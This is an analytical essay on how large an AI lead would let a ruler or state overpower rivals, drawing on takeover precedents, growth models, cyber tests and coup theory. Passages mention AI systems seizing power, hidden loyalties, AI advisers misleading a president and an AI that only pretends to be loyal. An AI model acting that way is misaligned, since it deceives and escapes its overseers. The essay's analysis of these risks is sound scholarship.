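The argument is mainly about chips. In one analysis it cites, Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much total computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study suggests that American AI companies would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's if Washington also stopped chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Anthropic wants Congress and the administration to stop both, punish distillation, and promote exports of American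 AI.

The company has a commercial interest in all three. Its models compete with cheaper Chinese ones, it has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and its customers might pay more if the alternatives were two years behind. It also openly aims to keep authoritarian governments from leading in AI. These interests don't make the estimate wrong. Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, also thinks that computing power largely determines who can compete, and that China is unlikely to narrow the gap much in the next two or three years. But Epoch AI doesn't predict a lead of one to two years, and since May the measured lags have stayed within the old range.

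Anthropic wants a long lead in AI to protect democracies, but someone who took over the US government would inherit both the lead and the export controls.

### From a lead to a gap

How much a lead is worth depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose capability doubles every *D* months. After *t* months, the leader's capability is 2^(*t*/*D*) times what it was at the start. A follower who is *L* months behind has what the leader had *L* months ago. Dividing one by the other gives the size of the gap:

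2^(*t*/*D*) / 2^((*t* − *L*)/*D*) = 2^(*L*/*D*)

The ratio does not depend on the date, so it stays constant as long as the lead and the doubling time do. The table shows how many times more capable the leader is.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |
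| 24 months | 4 | 16 | 256 | about 17 million |

A six-month lead makes the leader's AI about 1.4 times as capable as its followers' if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Faster progress can therefore turn a modest advantage into an enormous one even if the followers keep copying just as fast and stay six months behind.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares closed and open-weight models using data from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For closed models this length doubled every 5.5 months, and open-weight models were 4.4 months behind. Closed models could therefore complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long, so when they could manage 12-hour tasks, open-weight models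 could manage tasks of about seven hours.

Open-weight models were also improving faster in Mozilla's data, doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates had continued, open-weight models would have caught up with closed ones in about 11 months. But the rate for closed models may not have stayed the same. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data that Anthropic let it access. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

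If all closed models sped up in this way, so that the task length doubled every 2.75 months, and open-weight models stayed 4.4 months behind, the ratio would rise from 1.74 to about 3. This is still far from the values in the right-hand column of the table.

The formula also shows that a follower's lag can shrink without the follower getting any closer to the leader in capability. A follower that is always half as capable as the leader is one doubling time behind, which is 12 months if capability doubles yearly and three months if it doubles every quarter. AISI measured a shorter lag in hacking in 2026 than in 2025, but it also found that the frontier advanced rapidly in that period. The followers may therefore have cut their lag by a few months without getting any closer in capability.

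A single number can't really measure capability, and doubling it doesn't always mean the same thing, though all of the above assumes otherwise. A model that can handle a 12-hour task might be ten times as useful as one that can handle a six-hour task, or barely more useful, depending on the job. CAISI's scale uses the odds of success instead of task length, so a doubling there means something different. A model can also match its rivals at one skill and be far behind at another. Kimi K3 was level with its rivals on websites but far behind on Chrome exploits, where the ratio was 20 successes to none, a gap that no doubling time would have predicted. The table is best read as showing how sensitive a gap is to the speed of progress, not the relative strength of two countries.

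### Disagreement about what comes next

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, forecasts a lopsided bipolarity, in which the United States and China are the two AI powers and the United States is the stronger. His forecast isn't about one-person rule, but if it is right, a sole ruler in Washington would have one somewhat weaker foreign rival to fear, while a sole ruler in Beijing would have a somewhat stronger one. A ruler anywhere else would face two powers with better AI and would probably want the protection of one of them.

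Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman are less willing to predict a single future. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, they describe eight possible worlds, one for each combination of answers to three questions: whether AI will go on to superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier or is content to imitate.

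The first question is roughly about the doubling time in the formula above, and the other two are about the length of the lead. If progress levels off, the doubling time keeps growing and the ratio falls towards one, even if the leader has kept every secret. A follower who is six months behind then catches up in about six months, so a sole ruler of the leading country would soon face neighbours with equally good AI, whatever the ruler did. If AI goes on to superintelligence and copying is hard, a six-month lead could give a greater advantage than any previous lead in technology.

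In its essay on Chinese and open-weight companies, Epoch AI tentatively expects their lag to stay about the same for the next few years. One "wildcard" is that the companies with the most chips can run the most AI researchers. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the benefit of this as perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. METR's estimate suggests the change is already under way at one company. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be growing.

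The evidence so far fits Kahl's forecast better than the prediction that the leader will pull far ahead. China has stayed within a year of the United States on nearly every published test, and often within a few months. But these measurements come from a period when capability doubled every few months at the fastest, so they can't show whether followers would keep up if it doubled every few weeks. A lead over other countries would matter most to a ruler if progress were that fast.

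## How large an AI gap lets one state overpower another

A ruler whose country is a year ahead of every other in AI could still be unable to defeat any of them. Better AI gives power over another state only once it has produced better weapons, plans or cyberattacks and the ruler has used them successfully.

A ruler whose country leads in AI might want to disable every rival, while a ruler whose country is behind might fear being overthrown by a stronger state. Disabling every rival is much harder than overthrowing one ruler, because the leader has to succeed against all of them, including those with nuclear weapons, and then stop them from rebuilding. A foreign state that wants to end one person's rule has a single opponent and doesn't have to occupy the country. If it can break the ruler's machines, the ruler's own subjects may finish the overthrow. An AI lead too small to conquer the world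 could therefore be enough to bring down a ruler who is behind.

### From better AI to control of a country

Suppose a ruler has better AI than a neighbouring state and wants to control that state. For each of the usual steps, the table lists the work that AI could speed up directly and the work that takes physical time.

| Step | What better AI speeds up | What takes physical time |
|---|---|---|
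| Research | Ideas, calculations, simulations | Experiments with real materials |
| Weapons design | Plans, software, simulated tests | Building and testing prototypes |
| Production | Factory planning, control of robots | Building factories, mines and power stations |
| Deployment | Route planning, targeting | Moving machines to where the enemy is |
| Holding territory | Surveillance, administration | Keeping machines or people in place for years |

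Some uses of AI skip most of the slow work. An army can load better targeting software into drones it already has, and a cyberattack needs no new factory. Conquering and holding a large country would normally take all five steps, so the slowest step limits how quickly a state can turn a lead in AI into control.

### How fast factories could multiply

Production is probably the slowest step before the fighting starts. In the Forethought article, Davidson estimated that physical capital, such as factories and robots, would at first double in about a year.

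Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure with a different method. Binder used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and all output was reinvested. The economy would double in size about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months. The calculation uses American production methods from 2017 and assumes no new technology, so Binder thinks growth would probably be faster.

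The first doubling would be slower because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then two more to double again. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production currently doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. A shortage of precision gears limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output.

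At these speeds, a short lead doesn't give a decisive advantage in production. Binder points out that a state with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival, which would help enormously in a long war but wouldn't guarantee a quick victory.

In the comments on the article, Davidson explained why he later moved the start of his calculation from the point when AI first matched humans to the end of an intelligence explosion. He had originally reasoned that people learn to make better machines mainly by making a lot of them. Once the rest of the world had equally good AI, it would have more factories than a single AI company, learn faster and overtake it. When commenters asked about his original starting point, Davidson accepted that much smarter AI might learn more from each machine, and that the company could improve its robots over several generations before anyone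 caught up.

In the discussion below the Forethought article, he suggested that a company could most plausibly outgrow the world with a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital and robots that double in number every month, then even faster. He would still bet against this happening. The company would need almost 11 doublings to pass the $400 trillion of capital that Davidson attributes to the rest of the world. But a country that already had a quarter of the world's capital would need fewer than two to pass all the others combined, if their capital didn't grow.

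Holding territory also takes machines. Planners use a rule of thumb of 20 enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants, so controlling 8 billion people would take 160 million enforcers, or about 33 million robots working around the clock. At 500,000 robots a year, building them would take 66 years. Binder expects an automated economy to be making tens of millions of robots within a few years, which would remove this obstacle. The rule of thumb is unreliable even for a single country, but the calculation shows why a ruler with superb AI and ordinary factories couldn't police the world soon.

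Better weapons might make up for small numbers. In the podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the idea that a country with twice its rival's output could be 30 years ahead in technology, which would be enough for military dominance. Presumably this is because economies have taken about 30 years to double, so a country one doubling ahead would also have 30 more years' worth of inventions. A larger economy doesn't always bring such a lead, since the American economy has been more than twice as large as Russia's for decades and American weapons are not 30 years ahead. But the idea could hold for two countries that are both growing explosively, with one further along the same path.

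### A lead worth thirty years

Kokotajlo (2019) had already used the same figure of 30 years in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, which tried to work out how far ahead a country or an AI project would have to be to conquer the world. "Soft takeoff" here means AI progress that resembles the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, spread over many projects, without a sudden jump by one of them.

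Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo system for rating chess players, in which someone with 400 points more than an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 1910. Technology had changed war this quickly before, as when iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo concluded that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. He thought no state conquered the world of its own time because several great powers always had nearly the best technology and kept one another in check.

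Thirty years of progress would take three years if progress became 10 times faster, and 0.3 years (less than four months) if it became 100 times faster. Kokotajlo therefore argued that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be enough. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a soft takeoff would produce a single project able to take over the world.

Some current leads are in this range. The closest followers trail by about two to ten months on published tests. A four-month lead would equal 30 years of industrial-age progress if the world were advancing 90 times as fast as it did then, but little more than three years if it were advancing only 10 times as fast.

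The historical comparison favours the attacker, though, because the Germany of 1939 had already built its tanks and trained their crews. A state whose AI is 30 years ahead at designing weapons may not have built any of them yet. If its factory output doubles every year, it will be about 26% higher after four months. Kokotajlo's numbers hold only if production speeds up along with research.

Kokotajlo himself later noticed that he had also confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, he withdrew the argument that a project could easily keep its lead while progress sped up. Suppose a project has 100 secret ideas and its rival finds 100 a year, so the project is a year ahead. If the rival starts finding 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas give the project a lead of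 only about five weeks.

Kokotajlo compares two competing projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As the cars accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. Similarly, if both projects rely only on their own secret discoveries, the leader stays ahead by the same amount of time. If 90% of their new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, so the distance between them grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks sharply. In that case, keeping a three-year lead while progress becomes ten times faster is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

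Kokotajlo kept his estimate of how large a lead has to be. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. He was arguing against Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected slower progress. Christiano had agreed that a major power could plausibly pull ahead and win a war easily, but did not agree that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might take over the government instead of fighting it. In his 2025 exchange with Davidson, he estimated that if everything moved 100 times faster, a six-month lead would be like having weapons 50 years more advanced.

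### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Conquerors have also succeeded with a much smaller advantage. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) describes three examples. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and a few cannons, and within two years he had defeated an Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and by 1513 he had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from richer states, some of which had more cannons than he did.

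Kokotajlo doubts that the Europeans' better technology explains their conquests. He thinks 500 local warriors with Cortés' equipment would not have conquered Mexico. His guess, which he offers as a non-expert, is that the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of such encounters. He was writing about AI systems that might seize power for themselves, but the argument would also apply to a ruler whose AI advisers were somewhat better than everyone else's. Such a ruler might be able to overpower other states without any new weapons, using better software for existing drones and missile defences, together with good propaganda.

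Local allies are a serious problem for this reading of the conquests. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from peoples who hated Aztec rule. The Spanish won mainly by joining one side of a large war. Kokotajlo treats these alliances as part of his argument. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a mainly diplomatic process, in which each victory brings allies who help win the next battle. A conqueror who works this way never has to be stronger than all opponents combined.

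A commenter replied that the local peoples were using the Spanish too, and that the Spanish left most local power structures in place for years afterwards. Working through local elites meant the Spanish needed few resources to hold the empire, but it also gave them less control.

Relying on allies is a particular problem for one-person rule, because allies can refuse to cooperate. A ruler who conquered other countries with their help would again depend on people, at least until machines replaced them. The conquistadors are therefore a precedent for winning an empire with a small advantage, but not for one person ruling it alone.

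Disease is the other common objection. Smallpox spread through Mexico during Cortés' campaign, and a plague and a civil war had weakened the Incas before Pizarro attacked. After readers raised this, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the caveat after reading three histories of the conquests. Afonso is his best evidence, since neither plague nor civil war helped the Portuguese. But Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires, so he is weaker evidence about what it takes to rule a population. It remains hard to tell how much the epidemics contributed to the Spanish victories in Mexico and Peru.

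Pizarro's method suggests a danger that Kokotajlo doesn't discuss. Capturing one man gave the Spanish influence over an empire because so many people obeyed him. A country whose machines all obeyed one person would be even more centralised, so an enemy who captured the ruler, or could convincingly imitate the ruler's commands, might gain control of all the machines at once.

### Turning a ruler's machines

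A foreign state that attacked an automated dictatorship would find few armed factions to recruit, but it might be able to subvert the ruler's forces through their software. If a million robots run the same software, a single flaw could affect them all. Older dictatorships were less vulnerable to this. An attacker could bribe or persuade some of Stalin's soldiers, but couldn't change the loyalty of a million of them in one night.

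In the Forethought researchers' scenario of shared flaws, the attacker needs much stronger hacking abilities than anyone else, and a foreign state with better AI could have them. It might not need to take control of the ruler's robots. If the robots stopped working for a few days, the ruler would have no police or army, and probably no human soldiers to call on instead.

Hacking tests show how much difference one generation of AI models can make. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The network has stronger security than a simulation that a model first completed in April, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. Two new OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According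 to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

AISI ran the models with the safeguards that stop them from hacking switched off. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. A military network would have defenders who notice intruders and shut them out, and some of its machines might be disconnected from any network an outsider could reach. The test therefore doesn't show how likely a foreign state would be to disable a robot army.

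A small difference in skill might matter a lot in a long attack, because the attacker has to get through every stage. With 20 stages and an 80% chance of passing each one, the whole attack succeeds about 1% of the time. With a 99% chance at each stage, it succeeds about 82% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, and a real attacker can often retry a stage.

Other tests show a less dramatic change. The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on challenges that include attacks on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

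| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, complete attacks | 27% | 59% |

The newer model did at least twice as well on most of the tests, but neither model solved any of the elite challenges. At least in these tests, a ruler whose systems were as secure as the elite targets would have been safe from both models. If those systems were more like AISI's simulated network, the ruler might have been safe from the older model but helpless against the newer one.

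Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Even so, software makers had been issuing repairs at record rates. A dictator could order every office and factory to install them immediately, which might remove some of the usual delays. But a ruler with weaker AI would probably miss flaws that a state with stronger AI could find.

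The ruler could also give different groups of robots different software, disconnect the robots from outside networks or keep human troops in reserve. Varied software is harder to maintain, and disconnected robots are harder to command during an uprising. Human troops would be a good defence against hacking, but they could refuse orders, which is the risk the ruler automated the army to avoid.

A state with much better AI could use cyberattacks to overpower an automated dictatorship unusually easily, even if it had few robots of its own. A ruler who led in AI might use the same method against rivals, and it would work better the more they had automated. A cyberattack could also do great damage to a country that still relied on human soldiers, but the attacker would then have to defeat those soldiers.

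### Acting before the gap opens

A state with nuclear weapons may be able to resist one with far more advanced AI. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised this objection to Davidson's article. The American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either country because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed in the Forethought discussion that the article should have addressed this. He replied that a country with such a massive economic advantage would probably find a way eventually to remove its rivals' ability to retaliate, though he called this more speculative.

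If he is right, nuclear weapons only temporarily protect a country that is falling behind, and its government might want to act before that protection runs out. The country in the lead also has a reason to act early. Kokotajlo expects the first group with superintelligence to use its lead to slow down anyone who might catch up within months. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that this group might be able to hold rivals back for years.

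Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in their paper on superintelligence strategy, expect that if one state tried to gain a strategic monopoly through AI, others would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres if necessary. They expect each state to hold back because it knows this. They call the standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists advanced drone swarms, new kinds of electromagnetic pulse and decisive cyberweapons among the weapons that such a monopoly might rest on.

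If the standoff held, a ruler could keep control of one country but couldn't use its AI to dominate others. This kind of sabotage targets the ruler's AI project, so it wouldn't necessarily end the ruler's power at home.

The main problem with the proposal is that governments may not know when to act. A nuclear test is hard to miss, but an AI breakthrough might change nothing visible from outside the data centre. If a six-month lead can be decisive, intelligence that arrives three months late could be almost useless. But a government that acts too early risks a war over a project that was no threat. The state that is behind is also likely to be worse at hacking than the leader, so it might have to choose between bombing the leader's data centres and doing nothing.

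*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a paper from December 2025, is more pessimistic about where a race would lead. It assumes that AI could give one country an overwhelming advantage and that no international agreement stops the race. The paper then describes three outcomes:

- one superpower wins and dominates the world;
- a superpower that expects to lose attacks first, which starts a major war;
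- the people building the AI lose control of it, with consequences that could include human extinction.

A sole ruler of the leading country would get a worldwide monopoly only in the first case. A ruler of a middling country couldn't win the race or stop it, and would have to hope that the winner left their country alone.

The three outcomes depend heavily on the paper's assumptions. If two superpowers reached the same capabilities within weeks of each other, perhaps neither would have an overwhelming advantage, and both might survive with their AI under control. The same could happen if building and deploying weapons took long enough for the trailing state to catch up. The paper is therefore better evidence about the effects of a decisive gap than about whether one will appear.

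In *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt describes two ways rapid AI progress could lead to war. In the first, no peaceful arrangement is good for everyone any more, for example because one country is about to outmatch all others and can't convincingly promise not to use its strength against them. In the second, such an arrangement exists, but leaders fail to find it in time because they misjudge their position or don't trust an unfamiliar agreement.

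One-person rule could make both problems worse. A ruler whom nobody at home can restrain would find it hard to make a believable promise, and one person's misjudgement alone could start a war. But a single ruler could also accept an agreement quickly, without persuading a parliament or an army.

Cotton-Barratt's argument shows how war could become rational, but not how likely governments are to start one. States have often let a rival gain a frightening new weapon. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and expected to lose that monopoly. Leaders may prefer an uncertain future danger to a certain war now. They have been readier to act when the target was weak. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it feared would produce weapons material, and Iraq could do little to retaliate. A small country under one-person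 rule would be closer to Iraq's position than to the Soviet Union's.

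## Whether rivalry between states restrains a ruler or helps one

Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981 but did not try to remove Saddam Hussein, who ruled for another 22 years. While he was using poison gas against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish villages, the United States gave him intelligence and France and the Soviet Union sold him weapons, largely because they didn't want Iran to win the war. After he invaded Kuwait, an American-led coalition drove his army out in 1991 but left him in power. The United States overthrew him only in 2003, mainly on the grounds that he was hiding weapons of mass destruction, which turned out not to exist.

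A foreign state with better AI might tolerate a ruler it could bring down. Rivalry between states could also help such a ruler, by giving them an excuse to build a robot army quickly or a patron willing to supply one.

### Why states live with tyrants abroad

Overthrowing a foreign government can require a long and deadly war. Nearly 4,500 American troops died in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, and American forces stayed for more than eight years. An attack can also start a wider war if the ruler has nuclear weapons or a powerful ally. Many tyrants are useful to other governments because they sell oil, host military bases or fight a common enemy.

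Governments have been more willing to act against a tyrant who also threatened them. Idi Amin's regime in Uganda killed at least tens of thousands of people during the 1970s, and Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, opposed it from the start. But Tanzania's army overthrew Amin only in 1979, after Ugandan troops had occupied part of Tanzania. Fear of a future attack can be enough, as it was in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Fear that one country's AI will soon overpower everyone else's could be a stronger motive than most.

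Applying this to one-person rule takes some inference. A ruler who uses imported AI to control a middling country, attacks nobody and keeps exporting minerals would give foreign governments little reason to intervene, even if they could win easily. A ruler who took over the leading AI country would alarm every other government, but would also be the most dangerous to attack. The ruler most at risk of foreign attack may be one who frightens the leading powers but can't deter them.

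Even an inward-looking ruler might worry neighbouring states, because robots built for policing can cross a border. Foreign governments might also be more tempted to intervene if they could send robots to fight, because they would not have to explain soldiers' deaths to voters.

### An army that can depose its ruler

Amin himself had come to power in 1971 by overthrowing the president he served, Milton Obote, who had seen the danger and demoted him. Political scientists call Obote's problem the guardianship dilemma: an army strong enough to protect the government is also strong enough to replace it. The dilemma suggests that foreign rivals can endanger a ruler without attacking, because the ruler has to arm people who might stage a coup.

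McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this reasoning overlooks the fact that a general who seizes power inherits the country's enemies. If those enemies are dangerous enough, ruling the country may not be worth the trouble of a coup.

Their model has a ruler, a general and a threat from outside the government, which can be a foreign army or a rebellion. The army's strength, *s*, is its resources multiplied by the general's competence. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, and the threat has a strength of *T*. The chances of success are:

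Chance that a coup succeeds = *s* / (*s* + 1)

Chance that the army defeats the threat = *s* / (*s* + *T*)

Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, and serving a ruler who survives is worth *b*, which is less than 1. Losing to either opponent is worth nothing. A coup also has a cost, *c*, whether or not it succeeds. The general therefore compares two values:

Staying loyal = *b* × *s* / (*s* + *T*)

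Staging a coup = *s* / (*s* + 1) × *s* / (*s* + *T*) − *c*

A greater threat makes both of the general's options worse, but it lowers the value of a coup more. The general suffers the full losses from a coup immediately, while the expected value of the prize falls with the chance of surviving to enjoy it. The table shows the values for an army of strength 4, with *b* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.3, as in McMahon and Slantchev's graphs.

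| Strength of the threat | Chance of defeating it | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The general would overthrow the ruler when the threat is 1 and stay loyal when it is 4. A ruler who knows the size of the threat can prevent a coup by adjusting the size of the army. With the same values, and allowing for the cost of troops, the ruler would ideally have an army of strength 3 against a threat of 1. But the general would use an army that strong to overthrow the ruler, so the ruler has to stop at about 2.2, which cuts the chance of defeating the threat from 75% to 69%. Against a threat of 4, the ruler would ideally have an army of strength 4 and could safely have one of almost 4.5.

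In McMahon and Slantchev's model, no coups happen as long as the ruler knows the size of the foreign threat. They therefore attribute coups to rulers knowing less about the threat than their generals do. If the ruler prepares for a threat of 4 and the real threat is 1, the general has a strong army and little to fear from abroad. If the ruler prepares for a threat of 1 and the real threat is 4, the army stays loyal but has only about a 35% chance of defeating the enemy.

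As evidence, McMahon and Slantchev cite research by Piplani and Talmadge, who found that coups are less likely when a country is at war, and by Arbatli and Arbatli, who found the same for international crises. These findings fit the model, but they may have simpler explanations. For example, officers at the front have fewer chances to plot and find it harder to tell who would join them.

The model also assumes that the threat stays the same after a coup. The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 faced an overwhelming threat, and some acted partly because they hoped a new government could negotiate peace. A foreign state that wants a ruler gone can encourage such hopes by promising to stop fighting once the ruler is removed. External threats therefore protect a ruler best when the enemy would be just as hostile to any successor.

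In *Appendix C* to the article, McMahon and Slantchev point out that rulers might want to keep foreign enemies. A general who is loyal during a rivalry may become dangerous once the country has won it. A ruler could avoid this by provoking opponents, having several at once, or stopping short of complete victory. Foreign hostility would then help keep the ruler in power, although it could also lead to a war that the ruler loses.

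### When machines replace the generals

Machines that only follow orders do not decide whether a coup would benefit them more than loyalty. A ruler with an army of such machines could make it as strong as the foreign threat required, without weakening it to prevent a coup or needing a foreign enemy to keep it loyal. Automation would therefore remove one of the ways rival states have indirectly restrained rulers.

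Loyal machines would also remove the need to buy loyalty. McMahon and Slantchev expect rulers to choose generals from groups that already do well under the regime, and cite Syria under the Assad family. The army's advanced T-72 tanks went first to units led by family members or fellow Alawites. A ruler with loyal machines could give them all the best weapons without owing any group favours.

A ruler might face the same dilemma with the people who build and maintain the machines. A few engineers who could change the software would have more power over the army than most generals had, and fewer guards to fight. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can also betray a dictator by standing aside during a popular uprising. He writes that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime and so have little reason to save the ruler.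 Skilled engineers might be in the same position, since any new government would need them. A foreign power could offer them jobs, money or safety in exchange for access to the robots.

One-person rule, as this debate defines it, begins only when the ruler no longer depends on these engineers, and the period before that could be dangerous for the ruler. Officers who expect robots to replace them stand to lose their privileges, which gives them a reason to stage a coup while they still command troops. A serious foreign threat would help the ruler by giving the officers a reason to accept robots that the country needs for its defence, and it might make them less willing to risk a coup.

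AI could also change who knows most about the threat. *Appendix C* notes that generals have a reason to misrepresent threats, because an honest assessment might lead the ruler to restrict the army. A ruler with good AI intelligence systems would depend less on their reports. But if one company supplied those systems, its executives could mislead the ruler in the same way.

### Rivalry as a reason to automate and centralise

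Militaries would normally have good reasons to automate slowly. They would want to test whether robots obey unlawful orders, whether someone has hidden a loyalty in the software, and whether an enemy can hack it. The Forethought researchers expect competition between states to cut this testing short. A country has to keep upgrading its forces if its rivals do, and AI could make weapons improve so quickly that governments would fear falling behind much more than they do today.

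In Davidson's example, which depends on this kind of haste, a president insists during tension with China that military AI obey the commander-in-chief. In Forethought's version, the developers train robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots therefore carry out some illegal orders, including ones that could help the head of state seize power, even if nobody planned a coup in advance.

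Governments could reduce the danger without giving up robot soldiers. Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should work only abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and other AI systems, leaving the human army to deal with any uprising by citizens. A dictator then couldn't use the robots to police the country. Since the restriction would do little to weaken the army against a foreign rival, competition is a poor argument against it. But a leader in a hurry might leave it out, or find a way to treat protesters as foreign agents.

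Lethal AI weapons with no human in the loop may not be far off. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gives a 30% chance that a G20 country will field one by 2030.

Rivalry is also an argument for merging AI projects. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence before China does. Forethought accepts that a single project could invest more in safety and make theft by foreign spies harder, but thinks it would also make a coup easier. The project wouldn't have to compete for customers, so it would have less reason to share its best AI, and if it used its own AI to look for hidden loyalties, that AI might have them too.

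Both arguments appear in a fictional scenario that 80,000 Hours wrote to illustrate how power could become concentrated. In 2029 an American company called Apex AI automates AI research, and its competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government fears that China will use its larger industrial base to overtake the United States, so it combines all American AI development in a secret programme called Project Fortress. A nine-member council of officials and company executives runs the programme. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

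By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president wants to block a merger between Apex and its competitor Paradox AI that would give the combined company 60% of the computing power behind American AI systems. The council's economic models, which run on Apex technology, predict that blocking the merger would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the US, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped. The public's AI advisers, mostly weaker versions of Apex and Paradox models, also say the merger is in the national interest. By 2035 the executives could take over the council outright, but they already get the decisions they want.

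China's AI never restrains the executives in this story. Fear of it leads the American projects to merge and then protects the merger, and Apex is in the position of the general who knows more about the threat than the ruler does. The story is an illustration rather than a forecast, and 80,000 Hours doesn't explain how China went from being months behind in 2029 to stagnating with every other country by 2035. If China had kept up, it might have had both the means and a strong motive to expose or sabotage the council.

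Competition between countries can also make a coup harder. An AI company that expects foreign spies will tighten its security, and 80,000 Hours thinks this would make it harder for the company's own staff to give AI a secret loyalty or misuse it to seize power. But the security has to cover executives too, and governments worried about China may not think to check whether it does.

A ruler who takes power through AI still has foreign competitors, and one commenter on Forethought's announcement of the report expected that competition to stay reckless. The haste that helped the ruler win could then endanger them. If they have to deploy each new generation of AI before a rival does, they may eventually put an army under the control of a system that only pretends to be loyal.

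### Foreign AI as a source of control

The best evidence that AI already helps an authoritarian government stay in power comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared records of local unrest with government purchases of facial recognition AI. Their data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020, drawn from a database of world events, and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local governments bought more facial recognition AI after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest.

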